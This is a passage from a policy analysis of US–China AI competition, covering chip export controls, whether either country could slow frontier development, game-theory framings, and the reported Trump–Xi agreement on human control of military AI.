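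Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke acknowledge practical obstacles. The international network of AI safety institutes left out Chinese institutions, and Washington put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist.

#### Keeping export controls

People who think a chip shortage is holding China back usually want to keep export controls, as in the Council on Foreign Relations' analysis of that shortage. Someone can hold this position and still agree with Froman's criticism of the race to AGI. Chips that train models can also run them in factories, so people who think deployment decides the contest also have a reason to restrict chips.

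Another view is that the case for export controls depends on how soon superintelligence will arrive. When Trump approved H200 sales in December 2025, Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* defended the decision by arguing that AI progress had plateaued. If so, strict controls would mainly deprive American suppliers of a large market. METR's later finding of faster progress at Anthropic is hard to reconcile with a plateau, though it doesn't prove that superintelligence is near.

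Graylin would narrow the controls to military uses and weapons of mass destruction. He thinks broad controls push China to develop its own chips sooner and reduce America's future leverage. But he grants that they have limited Chinese companies in the near term and could gain time in a conflict. The disagreement is about whether the time gained is worth the later disadvantages. Huawei's shortage of memory suggests that the controls still gain considerable time.

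China's government has also restricted purchases of Nvidia chips, which complicates both sides' arguments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200 while they built up domestic alternatives, which he considered many years behind (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report). If Beijing keeps discouraging imports, lifting the American controls would help Chinese labs less than one would expect from their shortage of chips.

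### "We can't slow down unless China does"

The most consequential use of these readings is in an argument that Thompson says he often hears from people in the AI industry:

1. The United States must slow down AI development before someone builds a machine that escapes human control.
2. It can't slow down unless China does.
3. China won't slow down.
4. Therefore the United States can't slow down.

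Chinese priorities are most directly relevant to the claim that China won't slow down. They are only indirectly relevant to the claim that the United States can't act alone, and they don't affect whether such a machine would be dangerous.

#### Whether China would slow down

A government that cares mostly about deployment would give up less by agreeing to limits on frontier research. Hospitals and factories could keep using today's models, and officials could still meet the AI+ targets. The Chinese state is also used to regulating AI. Graylin notes that it reviews models before public release and is already slowing its own labs, though for other reasons, by requiring approval for purchases of Nvidia chips. He concludes that the claim China won't slow down "is not based on facts".

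Chinese leaders have accepted slower progress for the sake of domestic chips, but that doesn't mean they would accept it for safety. Even the *Qiushi* essay did not call for a slowdown. Leaders who don't expect superintelligence soon may see no reason to slow down. A focus on deployment therefore means China would give up less under an agreement, but it may also make an agreement seem less urgent.

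Chinese labs are moving the other way, toward AI that improves itself. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs, and Thompson reports that Chinese researchers are publishing more papers on AI that could direct its own improvement. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly believe in AGI but not in a superintelligence far beyond it, which would give them a reason to keep pursuing AGI and little reason to fear it.

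"China won't slow down" also combines predictions about what China would do alone and what it would do under an agreement with the United States. China probably wouldn't slow down alone while American labs raced ahead, but it might if an agreement bound both countries and both could check compliance. Nobody has tested such an agreement, so the evidence supports the prediction about China acting alone much better than any prediction about an agreement.

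#### Whether the United States could slow down alone

This depends more on what Chinese labs can do than on what Beijing wants. Suppose the best Chinese lab is six months behind and American labs stop for three. If the Chinese lab keeps its pace, the American lead shrinks to three months. If American labs stop for a year, the Chinese lab catches up after six months and could then pull ahead.

A lab that mainly follows others might not pull ahead so easily. Once it caught up to where American labs had stopped, it would have no newer American work to learn from and would have to find the next step itself, with much less compute. These points suggest that the United States could pause for less time than its lead and still be ahead, though with a smaller lead. They don't show that it could safely stop for years.

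Many safety measures wouldn't require a pause. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that their effect on the race is "so small that even the sign is uncertain". A rule making American companies spend 2% of their compute on safety tests would reduce America's advantage in computing power from about 7:1 to about 6.9:1. Better security could help the United States by making its models harder to steal. This reasoning applies to testing and security, and would not justify a long halt to training.

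#### Which game the two countries are playing

Matt Sheehan told Thompson that the United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. But he doubts the common claim that the first country to reach superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Bessent has argued that China could use such a system to disable America's cyber and nuclear capabilities, but Sheehan says that nuclear security specialists have trouble believing this.

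The claim affects which game-theory model fits the situation. A country that expects the winner to dominate permanently has a reason to race even if its rival stops, as in a prisoner's dilemma. A country that expects an uncontrolled superintelligence to harm everyone, including its maker, would prefer to stop if its rival does too, as in a stag hunt, where trust can be enough for both to stop. Bessent's view implies a prisoner's dilemma, while the *Qiushi* warning fits a stag hunt better.

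In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement needs inspection and penalties because each side would gain by cheating. A RAND paper on American strategy recommends preparing for this by developing technology to check whether countries keep to AI agreements, according to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*. The paper also recommends that the government spend money now on keeping open the options of racing and slowing down, rather than choosing between them, and on spreading useful AI.

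### What Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026

In late September, before a summit with Xi in Washington, Trump said he expected no moves towards guardrails on AI and wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026, quoting Bloomberg). By 26 September, however, the two governments had agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The White House also said Xi had accepted Trump's new name for the technology (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

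Trump went further after the two men met in Shenzhen on 19 November. He told NBC that both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that they "didn't get into the definition" of minimum, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day he spoke of "joint guardrails". jacquesthibs notes that China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail.

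Bessent gave the most specific account, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work.

The two leaders still disagreed about regulation. Trump said that same day that he opposed strong rules to control AI and wouldn't allow them. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted his warning that regulation could hamper innovation with Xi's call to keep AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) likewise described Xi as the one asking for coordination on security risks. Xi's statements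 suggest that China is willing to discuss limits, although a call for human control commits him to very little.

So far the agreement hasn't slowed either country down, because requiring an officer to approve an attack uses no chips and doesn't limit training. Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
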